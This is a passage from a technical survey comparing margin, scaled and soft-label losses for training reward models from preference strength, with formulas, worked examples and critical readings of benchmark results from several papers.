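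Publications from 2026 still treat the plain loss as standard. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) calls it the default for pairwise preference data, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) presents it without a margin. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists a margin as one of several optional remedies for reward models' weaknesses, along with length penalties and separate scores for different qualities. Lambert likewise says that using preference strength has not become standard practice.

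Researchers still use Llama 2's loss as a baseline for new methods. Both *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) and Xie and colleagues train this baseline on Unified-Feedback, a dataset with ratings, and set the margin m to the difference between the two ratings. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) instead estimates the margin and reports that the margin helps when applied to all the data.

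INF-ORM, the 70-billion-parameter model that averaged 73.8 in the Skywork comparison, is the source of the "margins" of 1, 3 and 10 in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*. Those numbers are actually weights, so INF-ORM's high score is not evidence for subtracting a margin from the reward gap.

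## Should preference strength be a margin, a weight or a soft label?

A developer can use a preference's strength as a margin, multiply the pair's loss by it (a scaled loss), or convert it into a soft label, which is a target probability that the chosen completion wins. In the fullest comparison on a large model, the scaled loss beat the margin by about one point on RewardBench. On smaller models, no method was consistently best, and policies trained with a margin, with weights or with neither performed almost identically.

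### What gap does each loss aim for?

For a pair with reward gap Δ, the three losses are:

margin: −log σ(Δ − m)

scaled: −w log σ(Δ)

soft label: −p log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) log σ(−Δ)

Here w is the weight and p is the target probability. *HelpSteer2-Preference* introduced the scaled loss, with weights of 1, 2 and 3 for "slightly better", "better" and "much better". A weight of 3 works much like including the pair three times in the training data. Afsharrad and colleagues trace soft labels of this kind to a 2024 report from Apple. They give 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 as possible targets for four levels of strength.

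If every annotator gives a pair the same label, the margin and the scaled loss have no best gap, because widening the gap always lowers the loss. With a soft label, the upward push on the gap is p − σ(Δ). It reaches zero at

Δ = log(p / (1 − p)),

which is 1.10 for p = 0.75 and 2.94 for p = 0.95. Beyond that point the push reverses and narrows the gap. Of the three losses, only the soft label stops the scores of two nearly equal answers from drifting far apart.

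When annotators disagree, the scaled loss has a best gap too. Suppose a share q of them choose A with average weight a, and the rest choose B with average weight b. The pushes balance when

σ(Δ) = qa / (qa + (1 − q)b), or Δ = log(q / (1 − q)) + log(a / b).

If 75% of raters choose A with a strength of 3 and 25% choose B with a strength of 1, the reward gap Δ satisfies σ(Δ) = 2.25 / 2.5 = 0.9. The reward model learns A's 90% share of the total strength rather than its 75% share of the votes. Only the ratio of the weights matters, so weights of 10, 20 and 30 give the same gap as 1, 2 and 3.

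The table shows the best gap in five cases. Margins and weights are 1 for "slightly" and 3 for "much", and the soft labels are 0.75 and 0.95.

| Annotators' labels | Plain | Margin | Scaled | Soft label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All say A is slightly better | no limit | no limit | no limit | 1.10 |
| All say A is much better | no limit | no limit | no limit | 2.94 |
| 75% A slightly, 25% B slightly | 1.10 | 1.78 | 1.10 | 0.51 |
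| 75% A much, 25% B slightly | 1.10 | 3.71 | 2.20 | 1.24 |
| 60% A slightly, 40% B much | 0.41 | 0.40 | −0.69 | −0.12 |

When all annotators report the same preference strength, the scaled loss gives the same reward gap as the plain loss, while the margin widens it and the soft label narrows it. The split vote already reflects uncertainty about the outcome, and the soft label adds it again, so the fitted probability is 62.5% even though 75% of annotators chose A. Soft labels therefore suit a dataset with one combined label per pair better than one that keeps every annotator's vote.

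In the last row, the scaled loss and the soft label both give B the higher score, against the majority. A margin can also do this, as in the earlier example with margins of 0 and 3.

### Which pairs get the largest updates?

An appendix to *HelpSteer2-Preference* compares the losses at four gaps and two strengths. The table adds soft labels of 0.75 and 0.95 and gives the push on the gap in brackets after each loss.

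| Gap Δ | Strength | Plain | Margin | Scaled | Soft label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.05 (0.05) | 0.13 (0.12) | 0.05 (0.05) | 0.80 (−0.20) |
| 3 | 3 | 0.05 (0.05) | 0.69 (0.50) | 0.15 (0.14) | 0.20 (0.00) |
| 1 | 1 | 0.31 (0.27) | 0.69 (0.50) | 0.31 (0.27) | 0.56 (0.02) |
| 1 | 3 | 0.31 (0.27) | 2.13 (0.88) | 0.94 (0.81) | 0.36 (0.22) |
| −1 | 1 | 1.31 (0.73) | 2.13 (0.88) | 1.31 (0.73) | 1.06 (0.48) |
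| −1 | 3 | 1.31 (0.73) | 4.02 (0.98) | 3.94 (2.19) | 1.26 (0.68) |
| −3 | 1 | 3.05 (0.95) | 4.02 (0.98) | 3.05 (0.95) | 2.30 (0.70) |
| −3 | 3 | 3.05 (0.95) | 6.00 (1.00) | 9.15 (2.86) | 2.90 (0.90) |

The appendix's argument for the scaled loss is that it keeps the loss below 1 on every correctly ranked pair, whereas the margin does not. But training depends on the gradient, and when Δ = 1 and the strength is 3, the gradients with respect to Δ are similar in size, 0.88 for the margin and 0.81 for the scaled loss. They differ more when the model misranks a pair with a strong preference. The margin's gradient can't exceed 1 in size, so a badly misranked "much better" pair gets hardly more correction than a misranked "slightly better" one. Under the scaled loss, it gets about three times as much.

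A margin and a weight have nearly the same effect on pairs whose reward gap is well above the margin. For these pairs, a margin of m multiplies the gradient by about e^m, so a margin of log 3 ≈ 1.1 acts like a weight of 3. In practice, the choice between them depends mainly on how much the developer wants the worst mistakes to dominate training.

That also makes the scaled loss more sensitive to a wrong label on a strong pair, such as when an annotator marks the worse answer "much better". According to the appendix, the scaled loss should still be less sensitive to wrong labels overall, because annotators make more mistakes on slight preferences, which have the smallest weight. NVIDIA's guidelines support this. Annotators were told to use "slightly better" when the difference was minor or a matter of taste, and to prefer the shorter answer if two were otherwise tied. Some slight labels therefore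 record only which answer was shorter.

Like the margin, the other two losses fit into the grouped code from earlier:

```python
gap = r[i] - r[j]
scaled_loss = -w * F.logsigmoid(gap)
soft_loss   = -p * F.logsigmoid(gap) - (1 - p) * F.logsigmoid(-gap)
```

If preference strength is used as a weight, its effect depends on how the loss is averaged within each prompt. Dividing a prompt's weighted loss by its number of pairs lets prompts with strong preferences count for more. Dividing by the sum of its weights gives every prompt equal influence, but if a prompt has only one pair, the weight cancels and leaves the unweighted loss.

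### The test on a 70-billion-parameter model

For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, NVIDIA had three to five annotators independently compare the same two answers. They rated which answer they preferred, and how strongly, on a scale from −3 to 3 with no zero for ties, but they could reject both answers as invalid. The researchers averaged the three most similar ratings for each pair and rounded the result to a whole number. They dropped the 10% of tasks in which those three ratings were more than two points apart and the 22% with a rounded average of zero. That left 7,118 pairs, of which 6,766 were for training.

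The researchers trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct for one epoch with each loss, because a longer run overfitted. In further runs, they started from a reward model they had already trained to predict helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4. The table gives RewardBench scores in percent.

| Starting point and loss | Average | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, plain | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
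| From scratch, margin | 91.5 | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| From scratch, scaled | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| From rating model, plain | 92.7 | 98.9 | 82.9 | 93.7 | 95.4 |
| From rating model, margin | 93.0 | 98.3 | 83.8 | 94.0 | 95.8 |
| From rating model, scaled | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |

The rating model scored 93.0 before any training on comparisons, so only the scaled loss improved it. The scaled loss raised the score on Chat Hard, the category closest to the training data, by about three points in both sets of runs. This is some evidence that the effect is real, although all the runs used the same pairs.

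Scores in the other categories can move by several points without changing the average. When trained from scratch, the model with the margin scored 4.1 points higher on Safety and 3.1 points lower on Reasoning than the model with the plain loss, but their averages were equal.

The researchers' choice of checkpoints adds to the uncertainty. They trained with each loss at three learning rates and saved the model every ten steps. From each run, they tested the three checkpoints with the lowest validation loss and the last one. For each loss, they reported the highest RewardBench score, so each number in the table is the best of up to twelve. The procedure was the same for every loss, but it raises all the scores and favors losses whose results vary more. With no repeated runs, a lead of 0.7 to 1.2 points is suggestive at most.

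The ablations changed the data and kept the scaled loss and the rating model as the starting point:

| Change | RewardBench average |
|---|---|
| None | 93.7 |
| Remove 42 prompts that overlap with RewardBench | 93.3 |
| Take pairs and strengths from differences in ratings | 92.9 |
| Keep the 10% of tasks with wide disagreement | 92.7 |
| Also average all the judgements, not the three most similar | 92.3 |

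Dropping disputed pairs improved the result by a full point, about as much as changing the loss did. The result for rating differences matters to developers who plan to derive margins or weights from ratings, because people who score two answers separately may give both a 3 and still prefer one. In this dataset, annotators showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings.

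The ablations don't include a run with the plain loss on only the "better" and "much better" pairs. Such a run would show whether the weights help by adding information about strong preferences or only by reducing the influence of doubtful ones. The published counts and spread of the labels imply that about 43% of the training pairs were "slightly better", 36% "better" and 21% "much better". After weighting, these groups make up 24%, 40% and 36% of the total weight.

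### What happened to the policies?

The same researchers used DPO to train three policies from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, one with each loss. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena Hard both measure win rates against a GPT-4 model. AlpacaEval 2 uses that same model as the judge, while Arena Hard uses a newer GPT-4 model. MT-Bench scores are out of ten.

| Policy | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
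| Starting model | 8.22 | 38.1 | 55.7 |
| Plain DPO | 8.66 | 40.4 | 52.8 |
| Margin DPO | 8.58 | 41.1 | 52.6 |
| Scaled DPO | 8.74 | 41.0 | 52.9 |

*HelpSteer2-Preference* concludes that scaled DPO performed best, but its results don't support ranking the three policies. AlpacaEval's standard error was about 1.7 points, more than twice the largest difference between them, and Arena Hard's 95% intervals extended about 2.7 points either way. Scaled DPO's lead is clearest on MT-Bench, but the researchers also used that benchmark to help choose checkpoints. All three policies scored lower on Arena Hard than the model they started from.

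The margin version probably tested margins only weakly. It worked best with β = 0.001, at which a margin of 1 corresponds to a log-ratio difference of 1,000. If β times the log-ratio difference stayed near zero, each pair's gradient was scaled by about σ(m), which is 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95 for the three strengths. The margin would then act like a scaled loss in which the strongest pairs count only 1.3 times as much as the weakest.

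Changing the data made a larger difference here too. Plain DPO on pairs derived from the ratings scored 32.6 on AlpacaEval and 47.7 on Arena Hard, losses of 7.8 and 5.1 points.

The researchers also used the best reward model trained with the scaled loss to train policies with PPO and with REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement-learning algorithm. They had raised this reward model's RewardBench score to 94.1 by extrapolating its weights beyond the end of training. REINFORCE reached 57.6 on AlpacaEval and 85.0 on Arena Hard, far above any DPO version. A PPO run with an older reward model scored 5.6 points lower on AlpacaEval and 9.3 lower on Arena Hard, but that reward model also differed in its data and training method. No run used a reward model trained on the same pairs with the plain loss or a margin, so the REINFORCE result isn't evidence for the scaled loss.

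### All three methods on smaller models

Afsharrad and colleagues trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with each method, on HelpSteer2 and on its successor, HelpSteer3. They tested the models on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, which focuses on subtle differences and resistance to style bias. Scores are in percent, with the best of the three methods in bold.

| Data and base model | RewardBench: margin | Scaled | Soft | RM-Bench: margin | Scaled | Soft |
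|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, Llama | **80.2** | 75.7 | 72.2 | **65.7** | 62.1 | 58.8 |
| HelpSteer2, Mistral | 74.9 | **80.0** | 69.4 | 60.7 | **63.0** | 53.5 |
| HelpSteer2, Zephyr | 76.8 | 78.1 | **80.7** | 62.5 | 60.5 | **62.7** |
| HelpSteer3, Llama | 77.1 | 78.1 | **80.5** | 65.0 | **67.3** | 67.1 |
| HelpSteer3, Mistral | 72.7 | **75.6** | 69.9 | **62.0** | 58.4 | 58.3 |
| HelpSteer3, Zephyr | 70.7 | **73.0** | 70.0 | **60.9** | 60.7 | 58.7 |

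The scaled loss most often scores highest on RewardBench, and the margin most often does on RM-Bench. Soft labels have the lowest average on both benchmarks, but they score highest in some comparisons. With HelpSteer2, they trail the scaled loss by 10.6 points on one 7-billion-parameter model and lead it by 2.6 points on another.

Such large swings suggest that something other than the choice of loss affected the results. Overfitting may be one cause, since these models trained for eight epochs and NVIDIA's overfitted after one. The comparison also has no row for the plain loss, so it can't show whether any of the three methods helped. Afsharrad and colleagues' own ordinal model, which learns the boundaries between strength levels, beat all three methods in three of the six rows on RewardBench and four of the six on RM-Bench.

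They also tested whether the gaps reflected the strength of preferences. They froze three of the reward models, fitted boundaries to their gaps, and predicted labels from −3 to 3 for 448 new pairs. The average error was 2.7 levels for the scaled loss, 2.2 for the margin and 1.7 for the soft label. This order makes sense, because only the soft label gives each strength its own target gap. But all three did worse than always predicting a tie, which would have an average error of about 1.4 with the mix of labels in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. The ordinal model did better, with an average error of 1.1.

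### Soft labels from rating differences

A soft label needs a rule for turning strength into a probability. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, use

p = σ(γ × difference in quality),

where γ is a constant. The best gap is then log(p / (1 − p)) = γ × difference in quality. This makes the soft label a kind of margin that the gap should match, whereas an ordinary margin is only a lower limit.

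The soft label depends heavily on γ. Kim and colleagues plot values from 0.5 to 4.4. Over that range, the target for answers one point apart rises from 62% to 99%, which is almost a hard label. They chose γ by validation accuracy.

The quality scores were GPT-4's ratings in UltraFeedback, on a scale of 1 to 10. On RewardBench, soft labels raised the average score from 63.6 to 65.7 for a 2-billion-parameter reward model and from 73.3 to 74.6 for a 7-billion-parameter one. The Reasoning score rose by 4.5 points for the smaller model but fell by 6.1 for the larger one, whose gains came mainly from Chat Hard, Safety and older preference datasets.

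Kim and colleagues also used the reward models to choose the best of 16, 64 or 256 answers to MT-Bench questions. With 16 answers, the plain reward models did slightly better at both model sizes. With 256, the soft-label models did better, scoring 5.28 against 5.16 at one size and 7.45 against 7.40 at the other. They interpret this as resistance to overoptimisation, in which a policy or a selection method finds answers that the reward model overrates. The pattern fits that interpretation, but the differences are small for a test of 160 questions. The scale of the reward scores can't explain them, because it doesn't affect which answer scores highest.

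Policies trained directly with soft-label DPO gained more in some settings. On MT-Bench, a 7-billion-parameter policy rose from 7.40 to 7.53 and an 8-billion-parameter one from 7.41 to 7.58, while a 2-billion-parameter one stayed at 6.1. The largest gains came from preferences that Kim and colleagues derived from Reddit votes. With these, the 7-billion-parameter policy rose from its starting score of 6.84 to 7.23 with soft labels, but fell to 6.49 with plain DPO. Vote counts are a noisy measure of quality, and a target near 50% limits how much the policy can learn from a nearly meaningless difference.

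The control experiments are more informative than the main scores. Softening every UltraFeedback label by the same amount lowered the 7-billion-parameter policy's MT-Bench score from 7.40 to 7.12, so softening alone doesn't explain the benefit. Discarding pairs with small differences also lowered the score on UltraFeedback, to between 6.93 and 7.07, but raised it on the noisy Reddit data from 6.49 to as much as 7.08. Removing these pairs was therefore enough to get most of the gain on the noisy data.

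Soft labels also improved calibration, reducing the average difference between the policy's implied confidence in a preference and its accuracy from 20 to 10 percentage points. During a third epoch, the plain DPO policy's gaps grew sharply and its MT-Bench score dropped, while the soft-label policy kept improving.

GPT-4 supplied the UltraFeedback ratings and also graded MT-Bench, so MT-Bench scores may favour a method that follows those ratings more closely. Kim and colleagues did not compare soft labels with a margin or a scaled loss.

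### Weights of 1, 3 and 10

The developer INF trained INF-ORM with the scaled loss, using GPT-4o to label the strength of each preference in Skywork's 80,000 pairs. INF first used weights of 1, 2 and 3, then changed them to 1, 3 and 10. It reported that the change improved performance but didn't give scores for the two versions. INF also replaced the usual linear output layer with a small two-layer network and averaged two trained models. The two models scored 94.3 and 94.4 on RewardBench, and averaging them raised the score to 95.1. That score put INF-ORM at the top of the leaderboard in December 2024, but it doesn't show how much the weights contributed.

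Steeper weights concentrate training on fewer pairs. With the mix of labels in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, weights of 1, 3 and 10 would give the 21% of pairs with the strongest preferences 59% of the total weight. Uneven weights lose information, which statisticians measure by the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw². For the same mix, weights of 1, 2 and 3 would reduce it to 84% of the actual number of pairs, and weights of 1, 3 and 10 would reduce it to 53%. These figures assume that every pair is equally informative. If strong preferences are more reliable, the weights recover some of the loss.

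*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) includes a comparison missing from INF's results. The baseline it calls "with margin" is actually the scaled loss with INF's weights. Six experts rated role-play answers as good, normal or bad. The loss weighted pairs by 1 if both answers had the same rating, 3 if the ratings were one level apart, and 10 if one answer was good and the other bad. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model and tested it on 500 questions with five to ten answers each.

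| Method | Role-play data only | Role-play and general data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain loss | 63.5 | 66.3 |
| Scaled loss | 64.2 | 67.9 |
| Ordinal model, no quality levels | 64.3 | 68.1 |
| Ordinal model with quality levels | 65.4 | 70.2 |

The scores average pairwise accuracy with three measures of how often the model picks out good and bad answers. The scaled loss beat the plain loss on all four measures in both settings, by 0.7 and 1.6 points on average. The ordinal model did equally well without using quality levels. It predicts a probability for each rating from 1 to 9 and trains on the probability that the chosen answer's rating exceeds the rejected one's.

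Adding the quality levels to the ordinal model concentrates the probability for good answers on ratings 7 to 9, for normal ones on 4 to 6 and for bad ones on 1 to 3. This helps the model learn how good an answer is in absolute terms. A weight on a pair doesn't capture that, because a pair of good answers and a pair of bad ones both get a weight of 1. The benefit depended on the labels. On general benchmarks, where GPT-4o supplied the levels with some manual correction, adding the levels changed the overall score by −0.3 to +0.7 points.

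### How well do annotators agree on strength?

A strength label helps only if it means roughly the same thing from one annotator to the next. *HelpSteer2-Preference* measured agreement with quadratic-weighted kappa,

κ = 1 − (average squared difference between two annotators) / (average squared difference expected by chance).

κ is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and the raw labels had κ = 0.489. If all six labels were equally common, two annotators of the same pair would typically differ by about 2.2 points on the scale from −3 to 3.

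Filtering raised κ to 0.843, and dropping the pairs with an average of zero raised it to 0.878. These figures are weaker evidence of agreement on strength than they seem. Keeping the three most similar judgements raises agreement automatically, even if the remaining labels are no more accurate. κ also combines direction and strength, and direction affects it more because the squared difference between −3 and 3 is 36. Two annotators who always agreed on the better answer but picked the strength at random would still reach a κ of about 0.85.

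If the strength labels were pure noise, the average weight would be the same whichever answer was preferred, so the scaled loss would have the same target reward gaps as the plain loss and lose only some efficiency. Random margins would still widen the gaps. Random soft labels would have the same effect as softening every label equally, which lowered the policy's score in Kim and colleagues' experiment. The scaled loss is therefore the safest choice when a developer trusts the preference directions but not the strengths.

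Afsharrad and colleagues tested their ordinal model with deliberately corrupted labels. Its RewardBench average was 84.3% with the original labels, and stayed between 80.8% and 84.6% when they shifted some or all of the labels by one level. They attribute this stability to the model's learned boundaries, which can adjust to a consistent shift. It could also mean that the exact strength level contributes little to choosing the better answer.

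## Can the margin be estimated without asking annotators?

Most preference datasets record which answer won but not by how much, so a developer who wants a margin for each pair has to estimate it. Researchers have used the votes of several reward models, the model's own scores during training, and measures of how similar the two answers are. All of these methods outperformed the loss without a margin in their developers' tests, but few of those tests isolate the margin's effect. The study that came closest to doing so found that correcting doubtful labels made PPO stable, while adding a margin alone did not.

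### Voting among ten reward models

In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues at Fudan University estimated preference strength for HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of 170,000 comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. They held out 10% of the pairs for validation and used the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 throughout. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Train ten reward models on the same comparisons, each in a different random order.
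2. For each pair, compute the ten reward gaps, their mean and their standard deviation.
3. Treat the pairs with the lowest means as probably mislabelled, and either flip their labels or soften them.
4. Train a final reward model with the mean gap as each pair's margin.

For about a quarter of the training pairs, the mean gap was negative, meaning that the ten models on average scored the rejected answer higher even though they had all trained on the opposite label. At the other extreme, one pair had a mean gap of 9.16, about three times Llama 2's largest margin. In that pair, the chosen answer refuses to reveal a singer's home address and the rejected one reveals it.

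To check these estimates, the researchers asked GPT-4 to judge the validation pairs. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest means, 54.4% of those with means near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest. The votes therefore help identify which labels to trust, at least by GPT-4's standard.

Suppose the ten models give a pair gaps with a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.6. The mean is positive, so the label stays as it is and the margin is 0.4:

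loss = −log σ(Δ − 0.4).

At Δ = 0 this raises the push from 0.50 to 0.60. Only the mean enters the loss, so a pair with the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.1 would get the same margin. But the standard deviation shows how doubtful this pair's label is. If the gaps follow a bell curve, two or three of the ten models score the rejected answer higher. A more cautious rule could set the margin to the mean minus the standard deviation, or to zero if that is negative, as it is for this pair.

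(The published formula puts the margin outside the logistic function, where it would have no effect on training. This is presumably a misprint, since the surrounding text follows Llama 2.)

To test the steps on parts of the data first, Wang and colleagues sorted the pairs by mean gap, divided them into tenths and trained a reward model on each. Models trained on the two lowest tenths did worse than guessing, and flipping the labels in those tenths improved accuracy. Models trained on the next two were right about half the time. On the highest tenth, a margin alone helped only slightly because the gaps were already wide. Soft labels helped more, and using both was particularly effective.

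They then trained on the full dataset with the plain loss and four alternatives: flipped labels, a margin, both together, and a margin with soft labels for pairs whose mean was negative. On the original validation labels, the plain loss and the margin alone reached the highest accuracy, which peaked at around 4,500 steps and then declined. With 32 pairs per step, one epoch takes about 4,800 steps, so the decline began near the end of the first epoch. On validation pairs labelled by GPT-4, the accuracy of these two versions fluctuated, while that of the three with flipped or softened labels was stable. The researchers conclude that the plain loss and the margin alone were fitting errors in the labels. The original validation set contains the same kind of errors, which would explain why these two versions scored highest on it.

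The difference carried over to PPO, which they ran without a KL penalty to make any instability visible. With the plain reward model and the margin-only one, the policy's distance from its starting point rose sharply late in training and fluctuated, while with the other three it rose steadily. Flipping labels without a margin was enough to produce the steady rise, so it can't be attributed to the margin. GPT-4 also compared the policies' answers to 100 harmful and 100 ordinary prompts. All four alternatives to the plain reward model, including the margin alone, clearly improved the answers to harmful prompts but made less difference on ordinary ones.

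Wang and colleagues trained the plain and modified reward models with the same learning rate and batch size. They report no repeated runs and give the accuracies as curves, so it is hard to tell how much the margin helps. They also didn't test these four versions on unfamiliar datasets.

### A margin from the current batch

Training ten extra reward models is expensive. In *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, Qin, Feng and Yang use only the model they are training. For each batch of 128 pairs, they compute the mean reward gap. Pairs with a gap below the mean get the mean as their margin, and the rest keep the plain loss. In code:

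```python
gap = r_chosen - r_rejected
m = gap.mean().detach()
loss = -F.logsigmoid(gap - m * (gap < m)).mean()
```

The call to `detach()` stops training from lowering the loss by shrinking the mean.

If the mean gap is 1, a pair with a gap of 0.9 gets a push of 0.52 and a pair with a gap of 1.1 gets 0.25. The method gives every pair below the mean the same margin, so it doesn't estimate how strong each preference is. It widens small gaps whether the model has failed to learn a clear preference or the two answers are equally good. The formula also increases the push on pairs with small or negative gaps, where the Fudan team found most of the doubtful labels, even though Qin and colleagues expect the margin to reduce the influence of ambiguous and wrong labels.

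Accuracy improved anyway. They trained five base models on six preference datasets, including HH-RLHF, and tested them on held-out pairs from those datasets. The table shows the average of the six accuracies, in percent.

| Base model | Plain loss | Batch margin | Range of gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 410 million parameters | 63.1 | 65.2 | 0.4 to 6.3 |
| TinyLlama, 1.1 billion | 68.5 | 69.1 | 0.0 to 1.1 |
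| Pythia, 1.4 billion | 66.5 | 67.3 | 0.4 to 1.7 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 66.9 | 68.0 | 0.3 to 2.1 |
| Llama chat, 7 billion | 71.0 | 71.4 | 0.2 to 0.7 |

The margin raised accuracy in all 30 comparisons, with a median gain of 0.7 points. That consistency is more persuasive than any single result, because Qin and colleagues report no repeated runs and some test sets are small. On a test set of 952 pairs, a gain of 1.9 points means about 18 more pairs ranked correctly.

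The 6.3-point gain may reflect a poor baseline. The smallest model scored only 58.9% on HH-RLHF with the plain loss, while the 1.4-billion-parameter model scored 67.6%. Every model trained for one epoch at the same learning rate, which may have been too low for the smallest. Since a margin acts somewhat like longer training, it could partly make up for a low learning rate. Training the smallest model with the plain loss at a higher learning rate would test this explanation.

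In a separate experiment, GPT-4 labelled preference strengths in part of HH-RLHF, using Llama 2's four levels. Margins based on those labels raised accuracy on the HH-RLHF test set from 60.8% to 61.7%, a gain about as large as those from the batch margin. A language model can thus supply the strength labels instead of annotators.

Qin and colleagues tested the reward models by using them for best-of-n selection, with n from 2 to 256. GPT-4 and a larger reward model judged the selected answers to 500 prompts. Win rates stayed above 50%, but peaked at n = 64 for the 410-million-parameter reward model and at n = 8 for the 2.8-billion-parameter one, then levelled off or fell slightly. The margin therefore didn't remove the limit on how hard a developer can optimise against the reward model.

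### Optimal transport between chosen and rejected answers

Li, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *APLOT*, use optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one collection of points onto another at the lowest total cost. The two collections here are the chosen and rejected answers in a batch of N pairs. Each training step works as follows:

1. For every chosen answer i and every rejected answer j, compute the difference in score, Δ(i, j), and the cosine similarity of the network's internal representations, S(i, j), which is 1 when they point in the same direction.
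2. Combine the two into a cost, C(i, j) = γ S(i, j) + (1 − γ)(1 − σ(Δ(i, j))), with γ = 0.5.
3. Find weights T(i, j) that make the sum of T(i, j) × C(i, j) as small as possible while giving every answer the same total weight. An extra term spreads the weights out and speeds up the calculation.
4. Set the margin of pair i to the sum of T(i, j) × C(i, j) over all j.
5. Subtract this margin from the pair's reward gap in the usual loss.

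The cost is high when two answers are similar and the model scores them about the same. It is 0.70 for a similarity of 0.9 and equal scores, but 0.12 for a similarity of 0.2 and a score gap of 3. Li and colleagues want difficult pairs to have large margins, the reverse of Llama 2's rule, which gave the largest margins to pairs whose answers differed most clearly.

The formula doesn't quite work as intended. The weights minimise the total cost, so high-cost matches get little weight. If matching a chosen answer with its own rejected answer costs 0.3 more than matching it with another, the higher-cost match gets roughly a twentieth of the weight. The margin of a difficult pair then depends mostly on rejected answers to other prompts. But comparisons never determine how scores for different prompts relate, so part of the cost of those matches is arbitrary.

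The size of the margins is also unclear. In the published formula, each chosen answer's weights sum to 1/N and no cost exceeds 1, so with 128 pairs in a batch no margin can be larger than 0.008. A margin of that size would raise the push on a pair with equal scores from 0.500 to 0.502. If the code applies the formula separately to small groups of pairs, or rescales the weights, the margins could be much larger. A developer who wants to reproduce the results can check this by printing the margins first.

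In the main comparison, Li and colleagues trained Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on 40,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback. The first column gives accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset, and the other three give accuracy on unfamiliar data.

| Method | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench judgements | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loss | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 | 64.5 |
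| Margin of 1 on every pair | 69.6 | 69.8 | 71.0 | 66.1 |
| Several models combined | 69.9 | 72.2 | 71.1 | 65.2 |
| Plain loss plus text-generation loss | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 | 66.8 |
| APLOT | 73.8 | 81.3 | 75.2 | 73.2 |

APLOT has the highest score in every column, but the comparison isn't equal. Li and colleagues copied the baseline scores from an earlier paper, and they compared values of γ on test datasets, which favours their method. They report no repeated runs. The RewardBench score above is the mean of APLOT's four category scores, although their table gives 74.1.

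With a larger model, the advantage over the plain loss nearly disappears. Li and colleagues used APLOT to train the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on Skywork's 80,000 pairs. The model scored 92.1 on RewardBench, compared with 91.8 for a plain Bradley–Terry model of the same size and 92.5 for Skywork's own model. Continuing to train Skywork's model with APLOT raised its score. Li and colleagues give the new score as 94.4, but the category scores average 93.4, a gain of 0.9 points. They did not run a comparison that continued training for equally long with the plain loss.

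They also tested best-of-n on 300 unfamiliar prompts, using Skywork's 27-billion-parameter reward model as the measure of true quality. For answers from a 7-billion-parameter language model, several baselines stopped improving or got worse beyond about n = 19, while APLOT kept improving up to n = 405. This is a better result than Qin and colleagues obtained. However, the Skywork model was trained on much the same preference data as the reward models being tested, so it may share some of their errors.

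For the policy test, they ran PPO on an 8-billion-parameter model. Its average on nine standard benchmarks rose from 55.7 to 56.9 with Skywork's reward model and to 58.6 with APLOT's. The APLOT policy did better than the Skywork one on seven of the nine. Because the two reward models came from different teams, the margin may not be the only difference between them.

### The Act-Adaptive Margin

Role-playing is harder to label in pairs because people disagree about what makes a character convincing. *Act-Adaptive Margin* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes the margin from what the language model has already learned about text, so it needs no labels of preference strength. The reward model is also trained on a text-generation loss, which preserves its ability to write answers while it learns to score them.

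An earlier version of the work, from 2025, gives detailed results for two reward models. One scores how well an answer fits the character's background, and the other scores how appealing the character is. The test sets had 1,000 pairs with characters from the training data and 1,000 with new ones. The table shows the percentage agreement with human labels.

| Training | Knowledge, known characters | Knowledge, new characters | Appeal, known characters | Appeal, new characters |
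|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loss | 62.2 | 50.8 | 58.2 | 52.0 |
| Margin only | 67.4 | 62.6 | 64.8 | 58.2 |
| Margin and text-generation loss | 73.8 | 63.4 | 73.6 | 59.2 |
| The same, plus data the model labelled itself | 74.4 | 64.4 | 73.8 | 62.6 |

Almost all of the improvement on new characters comes from the margin, while more of the improvement on known characters comes from the text-generation loss. The table doesn't include the plain loss combined with a text-generation loss. That combination would probably have been a strong competitor, since it beat the plain loss alone on all four tests in the APLOT comparison. The plain baseline also did hardly better than guessing on new characters, so there was a lot of room for improvement.

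On general tasks the gains were smaller. The researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on Skywork's pairs and tested it on RewardBench and on JudgeBench, a set of difficult questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. The margin raised the RewardBench average from 87.4 to 90.5 and the JudgeBench average from 66.8 to 68.1. Within JudgeBench, the mathematics score fell from 85.7 to 75.0, while the coding score rose from 59.5 to 66.7. Using margins assigned by GPT-4o instead gave 88.2 on RewardBench and 66.2 on JudgeBench, both lower than the scores with margins from the model's own knowledge.

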